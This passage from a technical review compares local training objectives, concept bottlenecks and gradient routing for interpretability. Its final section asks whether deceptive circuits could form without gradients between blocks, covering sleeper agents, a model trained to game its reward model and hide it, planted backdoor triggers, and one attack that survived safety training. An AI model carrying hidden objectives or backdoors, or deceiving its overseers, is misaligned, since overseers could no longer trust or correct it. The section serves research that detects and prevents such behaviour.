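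where noise is the randomness in the output that neither input explains. The engineer sets the five γ values before training. A negative value penalises what a positive one rewards.

| Term | What a positive weight rewards |
|---|---|
| Redundant | Passing on what the data and the context agree about |
| Unique to F | Passing on what the data contain and the context lacks |
| Unique to C | Passing on what only the context contains |
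| Synergistic | Combining the two into something neither reveals alone |
| Noise | Firing at random |

To train the neuron, a program runs a batch of examples, counts how often each combination of F and C occurs, calculates the five quantities and adjusts the neuron's incoming weights to raise G.

### Digits, bars and memories

Makkeh and colleagues tested three kinds of learning. In one test, a single layer of ten neurons classified handwritten digits. Each neuron received the whole picture as its feedforward input and one element of the label as its context, so one neuron learned to detect 0s, another 1s, and so on. In each neuron's goal, redundancy had a weight of 1. The unique and synergistic terms had weights of 0.1, which kept neurons from giving the same output every time. Accuracy averaged 89.7% over 100 runs, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

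Displayed as images, the neurons' weights resembled the digits, but so did those of the logistic regression. Without the label, both kinds of unit compute the same function of the input image. The weights are therefore readable because of the task and the single layer, with no visible contribution from the information goal.

In the unsupervised test, eight neurons saw images of 8 × 8 pixels in which each of eight horizontal bars appeared half the time. Each neuron's context was the activity of the other seven, and the goal rewarded only information unique to the feedforward input. In 298 of 300 runs, every neuron learned to signal a different bar. In the other two runs, two neurons signalled the same bar and no neuron signalled one of the remaining bars.

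The result is impressive for such a simple rule, but the neurons' simplicity probably helped. Each neuron responds to a single weighted sum of pixels, so it can't compute whether two bars match. A neuron that signalled this could also provide a bit that the others lacked, and it would be harder to interpret.

In the memory test, 100 connected neurons had to store patterns of 100 values. Each neuron received its own element of the pattern as feedforward input and the activity of the other 99 as context. Rewarding redundancy trains the rest of the network to predict each element, so the pattern can persist after the input stops. The network stored 35 patterns, while a classical Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, stores about 14.

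With 60 training patterns, recall failed even though redundancy stayed high. The information unique to the context had become negative and offset much of the redundancy. Someone monitoring only redundancy, the main quantity in the goal, would have missed the failure.

### Goals found by search

Two inputs aren't enough for a hidden layer, because if every neuron receives the whole label and maximises redundancy, many of them learn the same thing. *What should a neuron aim for?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) adds a third, lateral input, L, from other neurons in the same layer. Three inputs produce 18 kinds of information, and the noise term brings the number of γ values to 19.

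One of the 18 is information that the data and the label both provide but the other neurons don't. Rewarding only this kind gives each neuron a goal that is easy to state, which is to find evidence for the label that no other neuron carries. A network with 100 hidden neurons trained this way reached 92.8% accuracy on digits. Schneider and colleagues then ran six automated searches of 1,000 trials each for better γ values between −1 and 1, which raised accuracy to 94.9%. When they set the values to zero one at a time, four mattered most.

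| Kind of information | γ | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| In the data and the label, but not in other neurons | 0.98 | Seeks new evidence for the label |
| In the data and other neurons, but not in the label | −0.99 | Avoids irrelevant details that others carry |
| In all three | 0.33 | Shares some evidence with other neurons |
| Requires the data combined with either the label or other neurons | −0.97 | Avoids information that no input provides alone |

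Most of this is readable, but the method is not entirely local. The searches judged each set of values by the accuracy of the whole network, so the final output influences the hidden neurons through 19 numbers that they all share.

With 2,000 hidden neurons and at most 100 lateral connections each, accuracy rose to 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation. Deeper networks worked without a new search, reaching 97.2% with hidden layers of 800 and 200 neurons and 97.1% with layers of 600, 200 and 200. A network with layers of 1,600 and 400 reached 97.7% when each hidden layer received both the label and feedback from the output layer. Schneider and colleagues call these results preliminary and suggest that each layer may need its own goal, which would give layers explicitly different roles. They haven't yet tried this.

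On CIFAR-10, a network with 100 hidden neurons reached 42.5% accuracy with a goal found by a new search, 41.1% with the goal tuned on digits, and 42.2% with backpropagation. The match with backpropagation is weak evidence about harder tasks, because a single layer of 100 neurons does badly on these images however it is trained. The new goal emphasized sharing information between neurons more than the digit goal did. Schneider and colleagues interpret such differences as insight into the processing each task needs.

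A later memory study is a reason for caution about this interpretation. Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) improved the training procedure and compared several goals in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*. In their study, the "target" is the correct value that each neuron receives during training.

| Goal | Patterns stored per neuron |
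|---|---|
| Classical Hopfield rule | 0.14 |
| Redundancy | 1.59 |
| Redundancy plus information unique to the target | 1.62 |
| Redundancy minus synergy | none |
| Searched goal (i) | 1.68 |
| Searched goal (ii) | 1.70 |

The two searched goals performed equally well within the margin of error, yet goal (i) penalises information unique to the target (−0.27) and goal (ii) rewards it (0.48). A goal found by search is evidently one way to do a task and needn't describe what the task requires. Reading a goal also doesn't reliably predict its effect. "Redundancy minus synergy" stored nothing, although it sounds like a slightly stricter version of "redundancy". "Redundancy plus information unique to the target" is the ordinary mutual information between target and output, so high capacity didn't depend on PID.

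These capacities also describe a fairly easy kind of recall, in which the network starts in the stored pattern and has to stay there. Above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, the network could correct almost no errors in the starting pattern.

### The goal and the feature

Even a perfectly clear goal does not determine what a neuron will detect. In the bar experiment, all eight neurons had the same goal and received the same images, and their random starting weights helped determine which bar each one learned to signal. The goal explains why they learned to signal different bars, but finding out that a given neuron signals the third bar requires looking at its weights or its responses.

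Makkeh and colleagues found the same thing in a smaller experiment on neurons that signal errors. Each of 25 unconnected neurons received an observation and a prediction, which agreed 80% of the time, and its goal penalised redundant information and rewarded unique and synergistic information. Although the neurons had identical goals and input statistics, some learned to respond when the observation was high and the prediction low, and others learned the reverse.

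The digit classifier with ten neurons avoids this problem because each neuron is wired to one label. Hidden neurons receive the whole label, and their goal may even discourage them from having a single meaning. A neuron that fires only for 3s provides at most 0.47 bits about the label, because it is silent for most digits. One that fires for 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8 can provide a full bit. There are 126 ways to split ten digits into two groups of five, and a goal that rewards information about the label would reward any of these splits more than detecting one digit, provided the neuron can tell the groups apart. Training could therefore produce the opposite of the single-concept neurons that some Forward-Forward researchers are looking for. Schneider and colleagues report accuracy and the importance of each γ value, but not what their hidden neurons respond to.

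They acknowledge this limit, writing that their kind of interpretability differs from work on how a network solves a specific task, and describes "on an abstract level" the local processing that a class of problems needs. It shows what a neuron is trained to do with its inputs, which is useful for designing a network. Someone inspecting a finished network usually wants to know what the neuron detects and how later neurons use its output.

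The explicit quantities help locate faults. In the two failed bar runs, the duplicated neurons had noticeably low unique information and high redundant information. In the digit classifier, neurons that often fired for the wrong digit carried more information from the picture that wasn't in their label. Advocates of local training had hoped to trace poor performance to the part responsible, and these quantities let them trace it to individual neurons, at least in very small networks.

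But this kind of diagnosis doesn't require local goals. Blümel and colleagues measured the same quantities in classical Hopfield networks, which don't use PID in training, and found that redundancy was high when recall worked and fell when recall failed. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies PID to already trained language models. Researchers could compare an infomorphic hidden layer with the same layer trained by backpropagation, measuring both the information quantities and what each neuron responds to. Neither infomorphic classification study made that comparison for hidden layers.

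### Scaling up

The largest infomorphic classifiers have about 2,000 neurons and at most three hidden layers, and the largest memory network has 800 neurons. The studies so far have used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, artificial bars and random patterns, and none tested a convolutional network or a transformer.

Adding more kinds of input would also make the goals harder to interpret. Makkeh and colleagues suggest neurons with four kinds of input, which could combine two data sources while accounting for context and neighbours. PID has 4 parts for two inputs, 18 for three and 166 for four. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the full calculation as infeasible for six variables and recommends calculating only the parts of interest. An engineer could similarly set most of the γ values to zero, and the digit experiments suggest that a few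 nonzero values would be enough for simple tasks.

*A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) obtains explicit local losses in a different way. For each layer, the method generates a list of simple algebraic terms from quantities available there and learns a weight for each. A person can write down the resulting formula, but its terms have no ready interpretation like "evidence that other neurons lack".

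## Roles named in advance: concept bottlenecks and gradient routing

An infomorphic goal specifies where a neuron's information should come from, but not what the neuron should detect. Concept bottleneck models specify what to detect by training each neuron in one layer on a named concept, such as "black wings". Gradient routing assigns part of a network to a named subject by restricting which parts certain training data can change. Both methods name the intended role, so researchers can check whether a part's behavior matches it.

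### A layer of named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues divided an image network into two blocks. The first, g, takes an image x and outputs one number for each concept. The second, f, predicts the label from those numbers alone, so the network computes f(g(x)). Each training image needs a label, y, and the true values of all the concepts, c. L_C measures the error in the predicted concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the predicted label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two blocks with these losses.

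| Training | Loss for g | Loss for f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g frozen |
| Joint | λ L_C(g(x), c) + L_Y(f(g(x)), y) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |

Sequential training is greedy layerwise training in which the first block has a named task. Independent training separates the blocks further, because f learns from the true concepts and receives g's output only after training. The blocks in DiffusionBlocks are separated in much the same way. Joint training lets the gradient of the label loss pass back into g. It becomes ordinary end-to-end training when λ is zero and approaches sequential training as λ grows.

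The concept loss acts on each output neuron of g directly. There is no auxiliary head to undo any mixing of the neurons, so mixing them would raise the loss.

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The second was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The table gives the root-mean-square error (a typical distance from the true value) for X-rays and the percentage of wrong answers for birds. The end-to-end network had no concept neurons, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

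| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End to end | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Keeping the label's gradient out of g did not hurt label prediction on the X-rays but made it over four percentage points worse on the birds. It made little difference to concept error. All three bottleneck methods had much lower concept error than the probes on the end-to-end network, so this improvement comes from the concept labels and not from isolating the blocks.

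The same was true when the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and the researchers shuffled the pairings for testing. The end-to-end network got 62.7% of species wrong, while the three bottleneck models got between 48.2% and 49.6% wrong. The joint model did as well as the independent one.

### Correcting a concept by hand

If the network predicts a bone spur that a radiologist can see isn't there, the radiologist can change that one number and recompute the grade with f. This is a direct form of the intervention test because it measures how the network's own later block responds to the change.

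Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any corrections but the best once all ten concepts were correct. Its second block had learned from true concepts, whereas the other models' second blocks had adapted to g's imperfect predictions.

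Joint training could also make corrections harmful. With λ at 0.01 on the X-rays, which gave the label much more weight than the concepts, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. The second block was using the concept neurons for something other than their stated meaning.

On the birds, too, corrections helped the independent model most, partly because f received raw scores instead of probabilities in the sequential and joint models, so the researchers had to choose a suitably high or low score to stand for "true" or "false". Passing probabilities made the joint model respond better to correction but raised its species error from 19.9% to 22.4%. The simulation also generously assumed that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

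Low concept error doesn't guarantee that corrections will work well. When Koh and colleagues replaced the X-ray model's three-layer f with a single linear layer, the model's accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons they couldn't explain.

### How 0.91 and 0.93 can name a species

A concept neuron can be accurate and still carry information beyond its concept, which is leakage. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "has black wings". The true value is 1 for both species, so the concept says nothing about which bird is in the picture. But suppose g outputs 0.91 for every crow and 0.93 for every raven. To a person, both scores mean "almost certainly black wings". The second block can compute

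1,000 × (score − 0.92),

which is −10 for a crow and +10 for a raven. The usual conversion to a probability then gives ravens a 99.995% chance of being ravens and crows a 0.005% chance.

This code adds very little to the concept loss. If the two species are equally common, the average concept loss is 0.08344 nats, compared with 0.08338 if both scores were 0.92. That increase of 0.00006 lets the label loss fall from 0.69, the value for guessing, to almost zero, so under joint training the gradient of the label loss pushes the two scores apart. Under sequential training, g isn't trained on the label loss, but it may happen to give ravens slightly higher scores for blackness, and f can learn to use the difference. Under independent training, f's input is 1 for both species, so it can't learn the code.

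Correcting the concept now makes the prediction wrong. If an expert looking at a crow changes 0.91 to the true value of 1, f computes +80 and predicts a raven with near certainty.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of leakage, which it calls task leakage. It occurs when

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y),

where Ĉ is the concept's score, C its true value and Y the label. In the example, the true value provides no information about the species and the score provides one bit. The paper also defines inter-concept leakage, in which one concept's score reveals more about another concept than the true labels do.

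### Leakage with and without joint training

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by giving the X-ray model only one concept at a time. A single concept should predict the grade poorly. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the concept's true value. The table shows the error in the predicted grade for two of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

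| Concepts in the model | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second only | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Eighth only | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept did almost as well as one with all ten, and far better than the concept's true value would allow, so the single neuron was evidently encoding the grade itself. The independent model stayed close to the reference. Comparing the joint and sequential models is the most direct test of isolating the blocks, because they share an architecture, data and concept labels, and both train f on predicted concepts. They differ in that only joint training lets the label loss change g. The sequential model's much larger errors are the clearest evidence so far that isolating blocks can help keep a neuron to its assigned role.

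Margeloiu and colleagues also considered the sequential model close to the reference, but with the second concept it did noticeably better than the true value, which suggests some leakage. They had less success showing that the concepts corresponded to the right parts of an image. Maps of the pixels that influenced "wing pattern" covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit this kind of model.

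Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a first block to report two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining picture. They then froze this block and trained a second block to say whether the digit was odd or even. The true concepts are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

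Their explanation is that a concept's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, and even a tiny difference in score contains information about the image. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and position along that direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked in the same way.

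Another experiment used a label built from three unrelated yes-or-no concepts and gave a jointly trained model only two of them. The model scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a predictor that used the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875. Each of the two neurons assigned to those concepts also carried information about the third. Adding a spare neuron for the third concept didn't solve the problem, because the spare neuron didn't consistently learn that concept and sometimes picked up the other two.

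Local training therefore no longer rewards g for leaking extra information through its scores, but it does not remove that information. In sequential training, the second block, f, can still learn to use it. Independent training prevents f from doing so but leaves g's scores as informative as before, so a different second block could still use the extra information.

### Remedies and measurements

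The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1. In the crow and raven example, both scores become 1 and the code disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts revealed nothing about the label. A model with unrounded scores still predicted the label accurately, and rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. To keep some measure of uncertainty, the paper ran the concept block several times with random neurons switched off and averaged the predictions from the rounded scores. Averaging unrounded scores brought the leakage back.

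Rounding prevents leakage less reliably when there are many concepts. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a good deal about the digits. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) traces leakage partly to the choice of concepts. If the listed concepts don't contain enough information to determine the label, a model gains accuracy by passing the missing information through them.

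*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the problem in terms of the information bottleneck. A concept loss rewards a neuron for encoding everything about its concept, but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. The paper proposes adding such a penalty, which resembles the KL term in Smooth InfoMax except that it can leave information about a named concept unpenalised.

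Other researchers have focused on measuring leakage, because task accuracy does not reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose concept "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped it predict "male". To score leakage, the paper starts with the concepts least related to the label, adds more in order, and checks at each step whether the learned concepts predict the label better than the true ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly. On artificial data, their measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate.

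A concept model can have a low leakage score even if its concepts don't explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model in a single run of each. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

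*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that are harder to pass by accident. The first retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that they carry no information about the image or its label. If the model still predicts the image's label well, information must be reaching the prediction some other way. The second test replaces all the model's concept scores with true values and checks whether accuracy falls, as it would for the crow and the raven. The paper's own model, which accounts for dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" model whose last layer takes continuous scores as input leaked strongly.

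*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that some models are designed to let information bypass the concepts, and that blocking this leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. But if a model keeps the leakage, listing the concepts no longer explains its answer.

### Choosing what each example can change

Concept bottlenecks need a label for every concept in every training image. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) assigns roles with much less labelling and without any local loss. The whole network learns from one loss at its output, but the engineer decides which parts each training example can change.

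If a is a layer's list of activations, the next layer receives

m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ StopGrad(a),

where the mask m contains one number for each activation. The result always equals a, so the mask doesn't affect the network's output. During backpropagation, however, each activation's gradient is multiplied by its entry in m. If the loss would send gradients of 4 and 6 to two neurons and the mask is 1 and 0, they receive 4 and 0. Gradient isolation uses the same stop-gradient operation, but applies it to every activation at a block boundary for every example. Gradient routing applies it to some activations for some examples.

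Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient routing on an autoencoder that compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt them. They routed the gradients so that digits 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. They also penalised large values. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time. This separation wouldn't have arisen by itself, since an autoencoder trained on only half of the digits can normally rebuild the others quite well.

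In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues reserved a single position in the hidden state for the word "California". In layers 6 to 18, the gradient for predicting that word could pass only through that position. After training, adding one number to that position made the model write about California. The position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they hadn't routed. They regard this as a strength because labelling one word captured a broader topic, but it is leakage if the position is taken to represent only "California".

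### Removing a routed part

If a part contains a capability, deleting it should remove that capability and leave the others intact. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 0.7-billion-parameter model by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology texts and by 1.94 nats on ordinary web pages, so at that point the test showed only that the model depended on those neurons for text in general.

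The difference appeared after they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web pages and then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by retraining it on two examples. The loss on virology remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web pages. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the neurons had held information about more than those words. The neurons did have the planned role, but it was much less separate than the routing plan suggested.

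In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. To make the separation stricter, they masked the gradients of the weights themselves, because masking an activation's gradient still lets an example change the weights that read from that activation. They also switched off the reserved part while training on some of the other data, which taught the rest of the model to work without it. After training, they deleted the reserved part.

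An attacker would then have needed 92 million tokens of biology to retrain the model to its normal level, the same amount as for a model that had never seen the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. When the researchers trained an ordinary model and tried to erase its biology afterwards, 13 million tokens were enough to restore it. The routed model learned general knowledge more slowly, a slowdown equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation.

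### Incomplete labels

If engineers can identify all the text on a subject, they can leave it out of training, and routing has little advantage for removing that subject. Cloud and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove stories about trees and forests. When every such story was labelled, leaving them out produced the removal that was hardest to reverse. Routing removed more when only some were labelled, though it also made the model worse at other stories.

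The proposed explanation is called absorption. Through training on labelled stories, the reserved neurons learn to recognise forests. They then help predict unlabelled forest stories too, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. This depends on the reserved and ordinary neurons reducing one shared loss together. The effect didn't appear in a rival method, where separate groups of neurons handled the two kinds of story and never ran together.

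Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with a small part of each model reserved for Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled and could change the whole model. After they deleted the reserved part, the model did only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Gradient measurements showed that Spanish text mainly changed the Spanish part even without a mask, which supported absorption as the explanation.

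Absorption has limits. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reserves neurons for text that a model sees repeatedly and might memorise. Each passage has to activate the same reserved neurons every time it appears, and the method isolated memorised text less well when half of the labels identifying the passages were wrong.

### Separate modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters in which each layer had a small added module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the 800-million-parameter version was trained on a virology text, the text ran through both the main network and the virology module, but it always updated the module and updated the main network only half the time. The operator of the finished model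 can switch on any combination of modules.

They measured performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. On a simpler set of stories, the routed model scored 0.95 on subjects whose module was switched on, and separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. Larger routed models also closely resembled the filtered ones, though the researchers trained the largest only once. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since used routing in later stages of training to confine unwanted behaviour.

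Roland and colleagues also tested a method that isolates the parts more completely. They trained the main network without the four subjects, froze it, and trained a small adapter for each subject on top. With complete labels, this worked about as well as routing. When they labelled only half of the data, the main network was also trained on the unlabelled texts about the four subjects. With the adapters off, it scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for routing (lower is better). The adapters also interfered with each other when several were switched on, while the routed modules combined without loss, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand.

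The shared loss thus helped keep the roles apart, whereas in the X-ray experiment it undermined them. In a jointly trained concept bottleneck, the network can reduce the label loss only through the concept neurons, so this loss trains them to help predict the label as well as represent their concepts. A routed model reserves part of the network for information about virology, and the gradient from labelled virology text reaches that part more often than the rest.

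Names also refer to different things in the two methods. In a concept bottleneck, "has black wings" describes what a neuron should indicate about a particular picture, and each output can be checked. In gradient routing, "virology" describes the texts that trained a module. Switching the module off raised the loss mainly on specialised words, and turning it up gradually restored the subject without affecting general text, so the name predicts the result of an intervention. The name doesn't show which facts the module stores or how its neurons combine them. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate virology cleanly from ordinary biology where the two rely on the same knowledge.

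## Could deceptive circuits form without gradients between blocks?

A deceptive circuit is internal computation that makes a model appear to pursue one aim while it pursues another. Concept bottlenecks and gradient routing let engineers assign roles to parts of a network, but training might also produce a deceptive circuit that no one intended. If such a circuit needs many layers to work together, and layers learn to do so only through gradients passed between them, training blocks in isolation might prevent it.

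### Backdoors, hidden objectives and strategic deception

A planted backdoor is a rule that someone trains into a model, usually by adding poisoned examples to its training data. When a particular trigger appears in the input, the model behaves as the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. A model can have a backdoor without having an aim. For example, an image classifier that labels any picture containing a small white square as a truck has a backdoor, but it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

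A hidden objective shapes a model's behaviour more broadly, and the model doesn't reveal it when asked. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an example that Samuel Marks and colleagues built in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Other teams then tried to find out what the model was doing.

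Strategic deception goes further, because the model misleads people to achieve its aim. It might behave well only when it predicts that it will be tested, which requires it to represent what an observer knows or will do next. Most experiments study backdoors and hidden objectives instead, because researchers can plant these and then check whether a tool finds them.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved helpfully under evaluation but harmfully in deployment. These were closer to strategic deception than earlier backdoors, which mostly relied on odd strings of characters. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that a sleeper agent's trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in its instructions. The harmful behaviour survived standard safety training. Hubinger's team had chosen both the trigger and the behaviour,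 so the experiment showed that a deceptive policy can persist, but not that one would arise by itself.

### The argument for isolation

The case for expecting local objectives to prevent deceptive circuits has three premises:

1. Deception needs computation coordinated across depth. Early layers must recognise the situation, and later ones must change the output in response.
2. This coordination arises because gradients from later layers train the earlier ones.
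3. Local objectives remove the gradients that would cross from one block to another.

Even if all three were true, the argument would rule out only circuits that span several blocks and form during training. Someone could still create such a circuit by editing the weights directly, which doesn't require gradients to pass between blocks.

### How much depth a hidden behaviour uses

The most detailed maps of a planted behaviour come from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin sequence makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

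*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared these triggers with fake Latin ones in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Activation patching showed that the models assembled information about the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through all 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) of the 8-billion-parameter model.

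| Layers | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3–7 | Attention heads, which move information between words, gather the trigger's nine tokens at the last position | The strongest single head accounts for about 3% of the effect, and the top ten for 20–25% |
| 8–30 | The signal stays at that position | Disrupting the position stops the switch to French |
| 31 | The feed-forward part of the layer turns the signal into French words | It accounts for about 62% of the effect |

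Attention in layer 17 may account for another 22%, but that estimate varied widely between prompts.

This circuit fits the premise about depth because, in a model split into four blocks of eight layers, it would start in the first block and finish in the fourth. But end-to-end training may have used more depth than the backdoor needed. The first block would contain all the layers that recognise the trigger, so if that block had its own head and next-word loss, the model could learn to predict French there instead of at layer 31.

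Other evidence suggests that a hidden behaviour can fit in a much smaller part of a network. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* reports that an attacker who controlled one of four consecutive stages of a 1-billion-parameter model could make the model unsafe on 94% of prompts with a trigger word, and on about 60% after further safety training. That stage was trained with a loss at the final output, so the result shows that one block can hold a backdoor, but not that a local loss would produce one.

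The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on an added "shortcut" branch picking up poisoned examples early in training. The branch did so at first even when an attacker designed triggers to avoid it, and the defence cut the attack's success rate to 0.01%. Simple triggers may therefore need few of a network's layers.

Strategic deception presumably needs more computation than recognising three Latin words, but nobody knows how many layers it would take. Each block in SOLO's 1.3-billion-parameter model has six layers, and gradients pass between all six. A circuit that fits inside one block can therefore form there just as it would in a small end-to-end network. Blocks with fewer layers would leave less room for such circuits, but would also reduce accuracy.

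### Coordination without a backward signal

Under gradient isolation, a later block can still learn to use any information the earlier block sends it. But isolation removes the pressure on early blocks to prepare that information, which is why Moon and colleagues found representation myopia. Whether deceptive circuits could form therefore depends largely on whether they need specially prepared features or can use ordinary ones.

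Ordinary features might be enough for a sleeper agent to form. A block that predicts the next word can lower its own loss by representing the current year, because the year affects which events and people a text is likely to mention. A later block could then learn to use that feature to change the model's behaviour when the year is 2024, without sending any gradient back to the early block.

The Gaperon backdoors reuse existing components in a similar way. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued a text in French or German. The two lists shared about three to six heads, depending on the model and language, which is far more than chance would produce. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest overlaps were in layers 27 and 30, so the overlap is better evidence about how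 a backdoor changes the output than about how it recognises its trigger.

However, training the blocks in isolation could prevent some triggers from forming. Suppose a hidden behaviour should appear when exactly one of two rare words is in the prompt, and all four combinations are equally common in the relevant training data. Given only one word's presence or absence, the probability of the behaviour is still 1/2. If the first block and its head can only add up separate evidence from each word, their best prediction is always 1/2, with a loss of 0.69 nats whether or not the block keeps information about the words. A penalty on large weights could then erase that information, as it erased vertical position in the example of the two rings. The second block would have nothing to combine, whereas end-to-end training would have trained the first block to keep information about both words.

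This protection disappears if the behaviour requires both words. Each word alone then raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2, so keeping it lowers the first block's own loss. The protection is also weaker in transformers, because a word that is useless to the first block may still pass through its residual layers. Methods that make local training more accurate by preserving information for later blocks, such as InfoPro's reconstruction loss, would also preserve it for a hidden circuit.

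A narrow interface, such as the noisy label that NoProp passes between blocks, limits the information one block can pass to the next. But each NoProp block also receives the full input image, so each could detect a visible trigger on its own.

In split learning, a client runs the first part of a network and a server runs the rest. It is a useful contrast to local per-block training because gradients cross the boundary between the two parts. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two ways a malicious server might plant a backdoor in the client's part through the gradients it sends back, and neither worked. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists a later server-side attack that also manipulates gradients. The failed attempts suggest that passing gradients between blocks doesn't automatically spread a backdoor backwards, but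 they can't show what happens without those gradients.

### What each local loss rewards

Removing gradients between blocks doesn't remove the reason for a model to learn a hidden behaviour. If a share q of the training examples contains a trigger, the average loss of block k is

L_k = (1 − q) · L_k(ordinary examples) + q · L_k(triggered examples).

Any block trained on the poisoned labels or words has the second term in its own loss. Suppose one word in 10,000 follows a trigger and should be French. A block that doesn't respond to the trigger might give the correct word a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.91 nats. If it learns the trigger and raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69 nats. This lowers the average loss over all the text by only about 0.0006 nats, but training pushes every block that can recognise the trigger to learn the same response.

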